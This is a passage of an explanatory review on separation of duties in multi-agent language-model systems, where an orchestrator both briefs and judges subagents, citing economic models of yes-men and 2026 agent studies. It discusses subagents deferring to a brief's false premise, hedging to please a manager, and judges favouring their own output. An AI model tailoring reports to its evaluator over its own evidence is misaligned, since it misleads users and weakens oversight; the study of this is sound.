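# Separation of duties in multi-agent AI systems where one model instructs and evaluates

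## What does it mean for one model to instruct and evaluate?

A multi-agent AI system divides a task among several agents, each a language model that can use tools and work through multiple steps. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, briefs the subagents that carry out the parts, and receives their work. Often the orchestrator also judges that work and decides whether to use it. Accountants and security engineers try to keep people from holding both roles through separation of duties, the rule that no single party should both perform or order an act and approve it. It is less clear whether the rule helps when the parties are language models, perhaps copies of a single model, and there are few direct tests.

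Suppose a user asks for a report on the European market for electric cargo bikes. The orchestrator assigns the writing to a subagent and writes it a brief, or set of instructions. In the brief, the orchestrator states that sales rose again last year and tells the subagent to explain the growth. The user never wrote this, and sales actually fell. The subagent searches, writes 2,000 words and returns them. The orchestrator then scores the report against a rubric, a written list of criteria, one of which is how well the report explains the growth.

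A subagent that finds the real sales figures can correct the premise or write about growth anyway. The second choice would be deference, which means following an instructor's view when the agent's own evidence supports a different one. But if the subagent corrects the premise, its report will do badly on the growth criterion unless the orchestrator recognises its own mistake. Economists who study firms call the human version of this dilemma the problem of yes-men.

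### Four duties

The story contains four duties: writing the brief, doing the work, judging the work, and deciding whether to accept it. The last two are easy to confuse. A judgement is an opinion, such as six out of ten or a list of faults. Acceptance sends the report to the user, or closes the subtask so that other agents build on it. Whoever sets the pass mark controls acceptance, even if another agent supplies the score. An evaluator is an agent that judges work or decides whether to accept it, and an evaluator that is a language model scoring text is usually called a judge.

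*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that reads an answer and scores it in a single pass from an agentic judge, which can plan its evaluation, run tools and collect evidence. It warns that single-pass judges tend to favour long answers and their own patterns of output, and that they rate how correct an answer looks without verifying it. A single-pass judge of the cargo-bike report has only the text, which is fluent and matches the brief. An agentic judge could look up the sales figures, but only if it identifies the premise as something to check.

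### Two common patterns

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In December 2024, Willison relayed two of the company's terms that are still in use, orchestrator-workers and evaluator-optimizer, in *Building effective agents*.

Spring's *Building Effective Agents*, documentation for a Java programming framework, sets out orchestrator-workers as three steps of code: the orchestrator analyses the task and determines the subtasks, workers process the subtasks in parallel, and the program combines their results into a final response. No step scores the results, so they are accepted by default, and the cargo-bike report would go into the response unchecked. A developer who wants quality control will probably add it where the results come in, and the orchestrator is the obvious choice because it already has the request, the brief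 and the result. A system can therefore end up with one model both instructing and evaluating without anyone having argued for it.

In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call produces a draft, another assesses it and returns comments, and the first revises, repeating until the evaluator approves the draft or the loop reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists it among the three patterns the company sees most often in production and recommends it for outputs that need iterative refinement. The pattern separates drafting from evaluation but doesn't specify who writes the brief. A developer might put the loop inside a larger system where the evaluator takes its criteria from the orchestrator's brief. If that brief mistakenly asks for an explanation of growth that never happened, each draft can explain the growth better than the last without correcting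 the mistake.

### Three designs from 2026

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two duties about as closely as a design can. Its orchestrator has only two actions, "Delegate" and "Finish". "Delegate" creates a subagent from an instruction, a context, a set of tools and an underlying model, all of which the orchestrator chooses. The instruction states both the objective and the success criteria. The context is the text a model has before it when it answers, including its own earlier turns. The subagent sees only the instruction and the selected context, and it returns a summary of its work with any files and error messages. No other agent takes part in evaluating that work, so the orchestrator accepts it by moving on. "Finish" ends the run with the orchestrator's final answer. In the cargo-bike case, the subagent would not see the user's neutral request unless the orchestrator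 included it.

With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the model, the design solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, on the first attempt, compared with 66% for the best rival framework using the same model. So a system can do well on such questions when one model both instructs and evaluates. But the frameworks differ in many respects, so the comparison doesn't show what a separate evaluator would have added.

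In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a single orchestrator two modes, each with its own standing instructions. In "Plan" mode, it puts subtasks on a shared task board and writes instructions for specialist agents, called executors. In "Reflexion" mode, it audits what they return, marks each subtask as completed, due for a retry, in need of refinement or failed, and condenses the result into a summary. The planning side sees only this summary. The prompts describe the planner as the producer of actions and the evaluator as the auditor, with the final say on whether a subtask succeeded, but the same orchestrator fills both roles.

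The auditor's standard matters more than the titles. In Reflexion mode, the model must evaluate responses "strictly against the input instructions, not based on general knowledge". The template has slots for the subtask's details and the agent's response, but not for the user's request. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a voice message asks what share of a company's wholesale distribution Europe accounted for as of March 31, 2018. Agents transcribe the message, find two files, and divide Europe's 4,928 by a total of 12,226 to get 40.31%. The orchestrator passes every step. If it had mistakenly written 2017 into its instructions, the agents could have correctly calculated the share for the wrong year, since the same file holds the 2017 figures, including 5,690 for Europe, and a strict audit against the instructions would have passed that too.

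Orchestrator mistakes seem common enough for this to matter. In a failure analysis across four kinds of agent system, Zhu and colleagues traced 32.4% of failures to the executors and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. The orchestrator total combines bad briefs with bad audits, so it doesn't measure the harm of giving both jobs to one model, but it is a reason to check the briefs as well as the work. On their main benchmark, when the researchers injected a visible fault such as a network timeout, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, a 2025 model, nearly always chose the right recovery, scoring 97 out of 100. Yet it got every checkpoint right in only 29% of tasks, which suggests that visible faults may be the easy part of an auditor's job.

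*SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) divides the duties much further. In its most elaborate method, an orchestrator breaks the request into subtasks and sends each one to a trio of modules. A planner selects the tools, a worker writes the exact tool calls, and an evaluator checks the results against the orchestrator's subtask. When the trios finish, an Overall Evaluator compares the combined results with the user's original request and recommends either another round or stopping. An Iteration Advisor can turn down another round.

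The trio's evaluator would probably pass the cargo-bike report, since it judges the report against the brief. The Overall Evaluator at least has the user's wording, which doesn't mention growth, so it might notice that the report answers a narrower question than the user asked. It might still miss the false premise, because the request doesn't mention falling sales either, and the evaluator would need the figures to catch the error.

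Strehlow and colleagues compared four methods, using the same model in every role, and had a separate judge score the answers from 1 to 5 against human-written ones. The orchestrated method was the slowest and scored lowest, with 4.16 on tasks that need one tool and 3.71 on tasks that need several. This is weak evidence against separation, because the method also withholds tool details from the orchestrator. Two of the simpler methods allow a closer comparison because they differ mainly in whether a separate module evaluates the results. The method with the evaluator scored about the same on single-tool tasks (4.72 versus 4.68) and somewhat lower on tasks that need several tools (4.00 versus 4.20). Neither method has an orchestrator that briefs subagents, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about systems that do.

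| Design | Writes the brief | Does the work | Judges the work | Accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-workers in the code from Spring | Orchestrator | Workers | Nobody | The combining step, by default |
| Evaluator-optimizer | Left open | Optimizer | Evaluator | Evaluator, or a limit on rounds |
| Ruan and colleagues | Orchestrator | Subagent | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |
| Zhu and colleagues | Orchestrator in Plan mode | Executors | Orchestrator in Reflexion mode | Reflexion mode for each subtask, Plan mode for the whole |
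| Strehlow and colleagues | Orchestrator, then each trio's planner | Worker | Each trio's evaluator, then the Overall Evaluator | Overall Evaluator and Iteration Advisor |

### Three senses of "the same model"

Components shown separately in a diagram can still run on the same model. Strehlow and colleagues also tested a mix of open models, with Alibaba's Qwen for planning and evaluation and a model from the French company Mistral for the worker and the final text. They explain the choice partly by the accuracy of tool calls, which fell when they compressed a model to save memory. The worker and its evaluator therefore come from different developers, which might satisfy anyone worried that an evaluator will favour its own writing. But the planner and the evaluator share a model, so this arrangement should not reassure anyone worried about mistakes in the plan.

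One meaning of "the same model" is the same running conversation. When the orchestrator scores the cargo-bike report, its context still contains the brief it wrote and any reasoning that led to it, and its verdict depends on all of that text. This could lead to self-attribution bias, where a model rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

A developer can instead open a fresh conversation with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. The new conversation contains only what someone puts into it, so this evaluator need not know who wrote the brief. The two modes in Zhu and colleagues' design look closest to this arrangement, since each has its own prompt and inputs. Anthropic has also built a system with a separate planner, generator and evaluator. But the weights are unchanged, so if training left the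 model with the mistaken assumption that cargo-bike sales keep rising, both conversations start with it. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others, can also persist. A wrong assumption in the brief carries over too if the developer gives the new evaluator the brief as its standard.

People also use the phrase loosely for another model of the same family, meaning one from the same developer's line, with shared training data and methods. A newer or larger model in the family has different weights and may give the right sales figure, but it may just as well have learned from the same out-of-date market summaries.

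Neither self-attribution bias nor self-preference quite fits the cargo-bike case, because the orchestrator wrote only the brief and the subagent wrote the report. Evidence about how models judge their own prose bears only indirectly on whether they also favour work that follows their own instructions.

### Where the rule comes from, and what carries over

In a standard example from accounting, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so fraud takes three people acting together. The clerks can switch roles from one voucher to the next, as long as nobody issues the cheque for a voucher they prepared.

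Computer security researchers adopted a related idea in the 1970s. In 1973 the British computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that a lock with two keys is useful in computers as well as in bank vaults. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so one mishap or one dishonest keyholder is not enough to open the lock. By 1975 this "separation of privilege" was one of eight design principles for protecting information in computers. The Clark–Wilson model of 1987, a security policy for commercial data, made separation of duty one of its two main defences against fraud and error.

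The modern version is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards published by NIST, the US standards agency. According to the official discussion of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, it is meant to counter the abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk that someone can act maliciously without colluding with others. For example, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. The orchestrator that Ruan and colleagues describe does something close to both, since it decides which tools and information each subagent gets and then reviews the result. NIST also advises organisations to consider their systems as a whole, because violations can span several of them. This advice suits language models because two agents with different names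 in different applications may be the same model.

Separation of duties is partly meant to prevent theft, but that purpose matters little here because an orchestrator gains no money by approving a poor report. Two copies of a model can also agree without communicating, so they don't need to arrange to collude as clerks would. The Clark–Wilson approach included choosing people at random for a task to make collusion harder, but this doesn't help when every candidate has the same weights.

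The concern with error does carry over, and copies of a model are less suited than clerks to catching each other's mistakes. A second clerk is useful largely because they are likely to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose an orchestrator writes 100 briefs, and ten contain a false assumption that leads to a bad report. The evaluator accepts all 90 good reports. If its mistakes are unrelated to the orchestrator's, it might also accept two of the bad ones, so 90 of the 92 accepted reports (97.8%) are good. If it shares the beliefs that produced the false assumptions, it might accept nine bad ones, so 90 of 99 (90.9%) are good.

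Verifier gain, the usual measure of what such a check contributes, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Without any check, 90% of the reports were good. With the same number of model calls, the gain is therefore 7.8 percentage points for the independent evaluator and 0.9 points for the one with shared beliefs.

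## Why would combining the two roles distort the work?

In the example of the 100 briefs, the reports are fixed, and the evaluator either catches the ten bad ones or doesn't. But making the orchestrator the evaluator could change the reports themselves, because a subagent can tailor its report to what the orchestrator favours. It could also change how the orchestrator reads them, because the orchestrator would be judging the results of its own decisions. Research on human organisations, including mathematical models of firms and experiments on employees and students, gives reasons to expect both effects.

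### Paying for agreement

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers firms that rely on a supervisor's opinion of a worker because they lack an objective measure of the work. These workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's views. The incentive comes from the firm's need to get the worker to make an effort, so it exists even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss wants to know some number but has only a rough estimate of it, and an employee can produce a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge the employee's estimate by comparing it with their own, so the employee's pay has to depend on how close the two estimates are.

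Suppose the number is last year's percentage change in cargo-bike sales. The boss's estimate has an error variance of 1, meaning that its squared error averages 1. A diligent employee's estimate also has an error variance of 1, and a lazy employee's has 4. Both employees' errors are independent of the boss's. The average squared gap between the boss's estimate and an honest report is the sum of the two variances, 2 for the diligent employee and 5 for the lazy one. Paying for closeness therefore rewards effort, but an employee who finds out the boss's estimate and repeats it has a gap of zero and earns more than either.

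The boss loses information when the diligent employee echoes the boss's estimate instead of reporting honestly. If the employee reports honestly and the boss averages the two estimates, some of the errors cancel and the average has a variance of 0.5. If the employee echoes the boss, the average is just the boss's own estimate, with a variance of 1. Suppose sales fell by 3%, and the boss estimates a fall of 2% and the employee 4%. With an honest report the average is the correct 3%, but with an echo it stays at 2% and the boss sees two estimates that agree perfectly.

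An employee can also shift a report only part of the way towards the boss's estimate. The table shows the result when a diligent employee does this and the boss, unaware of the shift, still averages the report with the estimate.

| Shift towards the boss's estimate | Average squared gap the boss sees | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.13 | 0.53 |
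| Half of the way | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| All of the way | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An employee who moves a quarter of the way toward the boss's estimate cuts the visible disagreement by 44% and raises the error variance by only 6%. Mild deference therefore benefits the employee and does little damage in any one report, which would also make it hard to notice. A boss who knew the size of the shift could undo it, unless the employee had copied the boss's estimate outright and left none of their own to recover.

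Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm need not choose, because a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If so, the problem is rewarding agreement, and a boss could keep both roles under better rules. For instance, an orchestrator might write a rubric that gives credit for well-supported corrections to the brief. That seems worth trying, although an orchestrator that is confident about rising sales may not recognise a good correction.

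The argument depends on the truth staying hidden. Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments* models employees competing for promotion, who become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. By that reasoning, a subagent that writes code is at less risk if the system runs the code against good tests. The cargo-bike report is at more risk because the user may never look up the sales figures.

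### The brief gives the estimate away

The employee in Prendergast's model has to find out what the boss thinks, whereas a subagent can read it in the brief. For example, an instruction to "explain the growth" in sales shows the subagent that its evaluator believes sales grew, before it has searched for anything.

According to Overcoming Bias, a boss should hide an estimate for as long as possible, because once it is known, the boss can no longer encourage effort by paying subordinates whose estimates come close to it. Real bosses often reveal their estimates early. The post suggests that they want to signal dominance, or that they expect their own superiors to judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. An orchestrator has a simpler reason, since it has to describe a task to delegate it, but it can still leave out the answer it expects. For example, it can write "Find out how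 sales changed last year and explain why" instead of asserting that sales grew.

Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, analyse a manager who speaks first. The manager and the worker each have an opinion on some issue, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The worker hears the manager's opinion and then reports one, which may not be sincere. The manager tends to like the worker more when the two opinions are close, and inflates the worker's performance report accordingly. The firm also observes the performance for itself, with some error, and cuts the manager's pay if the two accounts differ. The worker's best choice is a weighted average of the two opinions:

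$$\text{reported opinion} = \frac{a \times \text{manager's opinion} + (1+c) \times \text{worker's opinion}}{a + 1 + c}, \qquad a = \frac{\tau^2}{\lambda}$$

Here τ is the effect of the manager's report on the worker's pay, λ is the penalty on the manager for a report that differs from the firm's observation, and c is the worker's cost of effort. Suppose the worker's opinion is 0.2, the manager's is 0.8, and τ and c are both 1. The worker reports 0.40 when λ is 1 and about 0.27 when λ is 4. The higher penalty applies only to the manager, but it makes the worker more honest because the manager can do less to reward flattery. For AI systems, this suggests that outside checks on an orchestrator's scores might reduce deference even if the orchestrator keeps both roles.

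In the same model, workers who misreport their opinions also put in less effort. But Rusinowska and Vergopoulos assume that misreporting makes effort harder and that managers like agreement, so neither is a finding about people.

### How workers respond to a known evaluator

*Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) tested the effect of a known evaluator in a laboratory experiment with 500 students in Lyon. The students first rated a painting, a piece of reggae and two political proposals on a scale from 1 to 100. Then, in groups of four, three students answered quiz questions and the fourth, the allocator, gave ten points to one of them and five to each of the others. The quiz players learned the allocator's rating on one topic, and in the main condition they could privately change their own rating on it before the allocator could see it.

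When players' ratings initially differed from the allocator's, they moved towards the allocator's in 57% of cases. In another condition, chance decided who got the ten points, so players had nothing to gain by agreeing, but they still moved closer in 32% of cases. Strategy seems to explain much of the conformity but not all of it. Robin and colleagues attribute the rest to a taste for conforming or to learning from someone else's view.

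The allocators received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to favour anyone. Many gave the ten points to the best quiz player, but players whose opinions were close to the allocator's were also more likely to get them. When the allocators' pay depended on the players' quiz scores, ability counted for more, but some favouritism and flattery remained. The experiment is only partly about deference, because a student who claims to like reggae isn't hiding evidence about sales.

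A field experiment in China comes closer to real work. BFI's *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2022), a summary from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, covers 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 townships. Each had two supervisors who assigned tasks and gave feedback. The economists randomly picked one of the two as the evaluator, whose opinion would influence whether the civil servant got a highly prized permanent job. Some civil servants learned at the start which supervisor would evaluate them, while the others found out only at the end of the evaluation cycle. The supervisors didn't know in either case.

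Civil servants who knew which supervisor would evaluate them put more effort into that supervisor's assignments and considered those assignments more important. The evaluating supervisor also rated these civil servants more highly than the other supervisor did. When the civil servants didn't know who would evaluate them, this difference disappeared, and both colleagues and supervisors rated their performance higher. The improvement occurred across the whole range of performance. The supervisors knew equally little under both schemes, so the change must have started with the workers.

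This is good evidence that people redirect their work towards a known evaluator. It doesn't show that separating the roles helps, because the economists hid the evaluator's identity without changing the supervisors' duties, and both possible evaluators gave instructions. The misdirected effort went mostly into real tasks, and the researchers could not directly measure unproductive flattery. A system with one orchestrator has no second supervisor to neglect, but a subagent could similarly neglect the user by serving the brief at the expense of the original request.

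### Managers who judge their own choices

The best-known evidence on the manager's side began with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Business students played an executive who funds one of a company's divisions, learns how it has done, and then decides how much more to give it. For some students, another executive had made the first decision. Students put the most new money into a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, in which people make further choices that justify an earlier one.

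Staw's finding is less secure than its fame suggests. Of the two replication attempts listed in a public atlas of replications, one failed (Białek and colleagues, 2021) and the other had a mixed result (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022).

Job appraisals are closer to what an evaluator does. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1982 classroom experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman. Participants acted as the vice president of a retail chain and promoted one of three candidates to run a store. They then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. A control group saw the same figures but learned that a predecessor had made the promotion. Participants who had chosen the manager themselves recommended larger pay rises, gave higher ratings and predicted better sales than the control group did.

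Schoorman followed this with a 1988 field study in a large public-sector organisation, where supervisors rated their own employees. Compared with employees they had played no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had helped to hire and wanted, and lower ratings to those hired against their view, though the negative effect was weaker.

Schoorman's result could also have arisen without bias, if supervisors were good at spotting talent and the people they wanted really did perform better. Angelovski and colleagues point out that the study had no outside standard that could settle this. The 1982 experiment avoids the problem because all participants saw the same figures, but they were only playing a role and had nothing at stake.

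Angelovski and colleagues therefore compared managers' ratings with those of outside experts. In their laboratory, managers recommended one candidate for hiring on the basis of a personality questionnaire. Each manager then supervised that person, someone they had passed over, and a third employee they had neither chosen nor rejected. The employees answered two questions about a short business case, and both the managers and three outside experts scored the answers. In all four versions of the experiment, managers either overrated the people they had recommended or underrated those they had passed over, relative to the experts. Giving managers a financial stake or experience of the task made them less lenient, but they still underrated the employees they had rejected. Managers who were better at the task were more biased.

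Other experiments mostly agree that people overrate those they have chosen. Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, had 210 participants choose between two candidates for a sales job and later rate someone's performance. Participants overrated the candidate they had chosen but didn't underrate the one they had rejected. Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, found that managers rated an employee higher if they had recommended that employee's promotion.

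Hiring is an imperfect comparison for orchestrators because the managers chose a person, while an orchestrator mainly chooses what to ask for. The comparison fits best in designs such as Ruan and colleagues', where the orchestrator also picks the model that runs each subagent.

An evaluator who had no part in a decision may still be biased towards it. In three of the four versions of Angelovski and colleagues' study, fellow employees who had made no hiring decision also favoured the manager's pick, giving the manager's choice more weight than their own reading of the answers. So an evaluator may need to be unaware of the earlier decision as well as uninvolved in it. In 1989, Dunegan tested separating initial decisions from later responsibility in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it as a way to reduce escalation.

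### The case for combining the roles

Separation is not obviously right, though, because a brief never contains everything its author wants, and the author is usually the best judge of what it left out. If the cargo-bike subagent returns a report that covers only Germany and the Netherlands, a separate evaluator using a rubric for the "European market" would probably reject it. But the orchestrator may know that another subagent is already covering the other countries, or that the user sells mainly in Germany and the Netherlands.

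A separate evaluator can also waste good work by rejecting it. Suppose one catches eight of the ten bad reports in the earlier example but also rejects nine of the 90 good ones. It accepts 83 reports, of which 81 are good, so the share of good reports rises from 90% to 97.6%. But nine of the 17 rejected reports were good, and the system has to redo them or go without. The orchestrator that wrote the instructions might avoid many of those rejections because it has more context about the task.

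Results also help the orchestrator plan. If a subagent asked to explain sales growth reports that sales fell, an orchestrator that reads the report can drop the question and tell the agent working on prices to look for discounts. A separate evaluator might return only "four out of ten, does not explain the growth", which leaves out the report's most useful finding. The evaluator could also pass along the evidence, but the orchestrator would then have to read much of what the evaluator had just read.

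The orchestrator usually has to read the results anyway to combine them, so judging them at the same time takes little extra work. A separate evaluator has to read everything from scratch and may have to repeat the searches.

A bias towards agreement can be useful. Robin and colleagues note that favouring people with similar opinions could help an organisation if it makes communication easier, though they doubt that the benefit survives when the opinions are insincere. A subagent should also follow its brief closely most of the time. If orchestrators' assumptions are nearly always right and errors are easy to fix, deference and lenient scoring may do too little harm to justify adding a second evaluator. The case for separation is strongest where a wrong premise is plausible, harmful and unlikely to be noticed later.

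### Predictions for language models

The theory of yes-men predicts that a subagent will shift its report towards the view in its brief, and further if it expects the brief's author to score the work. A clean test would keep the brief the same and change only who the subagent thinks will evaluate it. Otherwise the experiment would measure obedience to instructions, which could be just as strong with a separate evaluator.

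The research on managers predicts that an orchestrator will give a higher score to work that follows its own brief than to equally good work that follows someone else's. Researchers can test this by holding the report fixed and varying who wrote the instructions.

Both predictions rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI models. The employees in Prendergast's model want money, and a subagent earns nothing during a run. Any incentive would have to come from training, where developers might have rewarded the subagent for answers that evaluators liked. Still, the students in Lyon conformed a third of the time when conforming couldn't pay, so a lack of incentives during the run doesn't guarantee independence.

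An employee learns a manager's preferences over months, while a subagent often starts with only its brief and some selected context. The subagent therefore has less information about which answer will score well, but it doesn't need more if the brief states the expected answer. A developer can also remove an orchestrator's earlier decisions from its context, whereas a manager can't forget having hired someone. This makes one possible cause of lenient scoring much easier to eliminate than it is in an office.

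Managers may also defend a bad hire because admitting the mistake would embarrass them. An orchestrator has no career to protect, but it could still reproduce the habit, because models learn from text by people who defend their past choices. That possibility is a reason to test models for it, and researchers have repeated Staw's experiment on a language model.

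## Do subagents defer to the agent that directs them?

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, came fairly close to a clean test of deference by varying a manager's power over its workers. In their experiment at Leiden University, two teams of agents wrote the same reports. One team's manager could send work back for revision, and the other's could only comment. The agents received no training during the experiment, so it tested behavior the models already had.

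### A manager that can demand revisions

A hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, in 86 runs. A Researcher gathered specifications and customer reviews, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer produced the report, a Critic checked its claims, and a Manager moved the work along. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject an agent's output and order a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat team, the Manager had to pass the work forward, and the run ended after the Critic's review. Five models from different developers filled the roles at random, with the same assignment for both reports on a laptop.

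The hierarchical Manager nearly combines the two roles, since it instructs the workers and usually decides whether their work is good enough.

The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5. Writing Clarity covered structure, coherence and conciseness, while Utility covered recommendations, root causes and strategic depth.

| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
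| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing Clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used by the whole team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat team did better on Utility (d = 0.42) and Writing Clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average gap between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The gaps in the scores were small, at about a tenth of a point. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Its reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", which is only about two extra words in a report of roughly a thousand.

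### What the revisions changed

The final scores can't show whether the harm came from having a powerful manager or from the revisions it ordered. Each order to revise was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in Writing Clarity, but this doesn't show that revising caused the drop, because the Manager chose what to send back and may have picked the weaker work. Excluding the three runs in which the Manager asked for a third revision and hit the limit also halves the drop.

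Comparing successive drafts avoids this problem and provides the strongest evidence in the experiment. The hierarchical Writer's first draft had 3.57 hedging words per 1,000, and chance could explain the difference from the flat team's 3.30. The two teams' first drafts were also similar in length and range of vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised, hedging rose from 3.50 to 5.45 per 1,000 words, while the laptop, the models and the roles stayed the same. The drafts that the Writer revised started with about as much hedging as the rest, so the Manager doesn't seem to have picked out unusually confident ones. The count comes from a fixed list of words, so it doesn't depend on the judges' taste.

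The Writer rarely reconsidered the report. The median revision kept 88% of the old text and added about 30 words, and none of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite. A typical change might turn "poor cooling causes the shutdowns" into "poor cooling may cause the shutdowns" and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged.

The Manager could order a revision but couldn't punish the Writer for ignoring it, so the theory of yes-men, which relies on pay, can't explain why the Writer complied. The Writer behaved more like the students in Lyon who conformed without any reward. Agachan and colleagues attribute the compliance to the models' having learned from human ratings to go along with authoritative requests. If they are right, taking scoring away from an orchestrator won't necessarily stop its subagents from deferring to it.

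### Is it deference?

No team in the experiment has a Writer that revises without being ordered to. In most of the revised runs, the Writer changed the report after the Critic had reviewed it, whereas the flat team's run ended before the Writer could respond to the Critic. The experiment therefore compares revised reports with unrevised ones. A Writer might hedge just as much if a colleague passed on the same objections without giving orders. The two Managers' instructions also differ in more than authority, because the flat Manager follows a fixed sequence and reviews only the latest output, while the hierarchical Manager reviews everything.

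Some of the hedging may also be justified. The researchers collected only about ten customer reviews per laptop, and a claim about why a product fails should be tentative if it is based on ten reviews. The Critic also had a tool that labelled claims as verified, partly verified or unverified, and a careful writer would soften an unverified claim. The researchers acknowledge that a list of hedging words can't distinguish justified caution from evasion, so the argument that hedging did harm depends on the judges' scores.

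Those scores are shaky because the judges' agreement was low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it was between 0.08 and 0.17 for Writing Clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for Utility. But all five judges favoured the flat team on Utility, and that result holds when any one of them is removed. The Writing Clarity result is weaker, because it is no longer statistically significant by the usual threshold if any one of three particular judges is removed. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19, so their preferences neither confirm nor contradict the judges' scores.

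The researchers also didn't give the Writer any deliberately mistaken orders, so it never clearly had to choose between an order and its own evidence. Their experiment is direct evidence that agents tend to respond to an order to revise with small, cautious edits, but only indirect evidence that they give up correct conclusions.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Other researchers have compared flat and hierarchical teams, with conflicting results. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. In the hierarchical teams, a leader told each subordinate how to approach a question, then chose the final answer and could override the majority. In the flat teams, the agents discussed the question as equals and voted. The flat teams did better by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

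The flat teams' advantage might come entirely from voting, which can cancel out individual mistakes in a way that a single leader's decision can't, and not from deference. So although the leader here both instructs and evaluates, the result may not count against combining those roles. The paper's figures also conflict. Its accuracy table has flat teams ahead by 7 to 14 points on Social IQa, a test of social reasoning, while its statistical comparison gives an average gap of only 0.9 points on the same test.

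Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found the opposite on two of their three benchmarks. In their company-like hierarchy, executives plan, workers draft and review, and a final layer settles the answer and checks its format. The hierarchy raised GPT-5 mini's score from 29 to 63 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and from 50 to 69 on MuSiQue, where the answer depends on several paragraphs. The other two models also improved on both tests. The hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, whereas the Leiden hierarchy used more.

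Part of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining to answer. GPT-5 mini's flat team declined 3% of the unanswerable questions, and its hierarchy declined 23%. But this can't be the main explanation. Even if every question in the test had been unanswerable, declining another 20% of them would have added about 20 points, and the score rose by 35.

Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps when answers are checkable and hurts when the work is open-ended, because a manager can check a short answer against the evidence but can only give an opinion on a strategy report. This is plausible and fits their results. The laptops' specifications were easy to check, but 85 of the 86 reports got every one right, so the Manager had no specifications to correct in those 85.

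But a task isn't "checkable" just because the researchers have an answer key. All four of Muralidharan and colleagues' tests have one, and the flat teams still won. Their advantage was statistically significant only on the two commonsense tests, although the questions on the two social tests would seem more open-ended. MuSR, a set of puzzles about long stories, also has an answer key, and the flat team beat Wang and colleagues' hierarchy on it with two of three models. Wang and colleagues also report smaller gains on multiple-choice tests, where answers are easiest to mark.

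A better explanation is what the leader can check while the team is working. On SQuAD 2.0, the leader can check answers against the passage, but on a commonsense question it has no text to consult and can only weigh its own opinion against the other agents'.

| Task | What a leader can check an answer against | Which team did better |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA (commonsense) | Its own knowledge | Flat |
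| Social IQa and implicit hate (social judgement) | Its own knowledge | No significant difference |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A short passage | Hierarchical, with all three models |
| MuSiQue | Several paragraphs | Hierarchical, with all three models |
| MuSR | A long story that leaves the answer implicit | Flat, with two of three models |
| Laptop specifications | The product listing | No difference |
| Laptop analysis | A handful of customer reviews | Flat |

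This version fits the results reasonably well, but it was formed after them, and no experiment here varied only what a leader could check. Separation of duties is another possible explanation. The leaders in the Leiden and Muralidharan experiments both give instructions and judge the results, and their teams did worse or no better. In Wang and colleagues' hierarchy, the executives plan and a separate Reviewer checks the draft. The teams differ in too many other ways for us to choose between the two explanations.

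### When a correct answer is rejected

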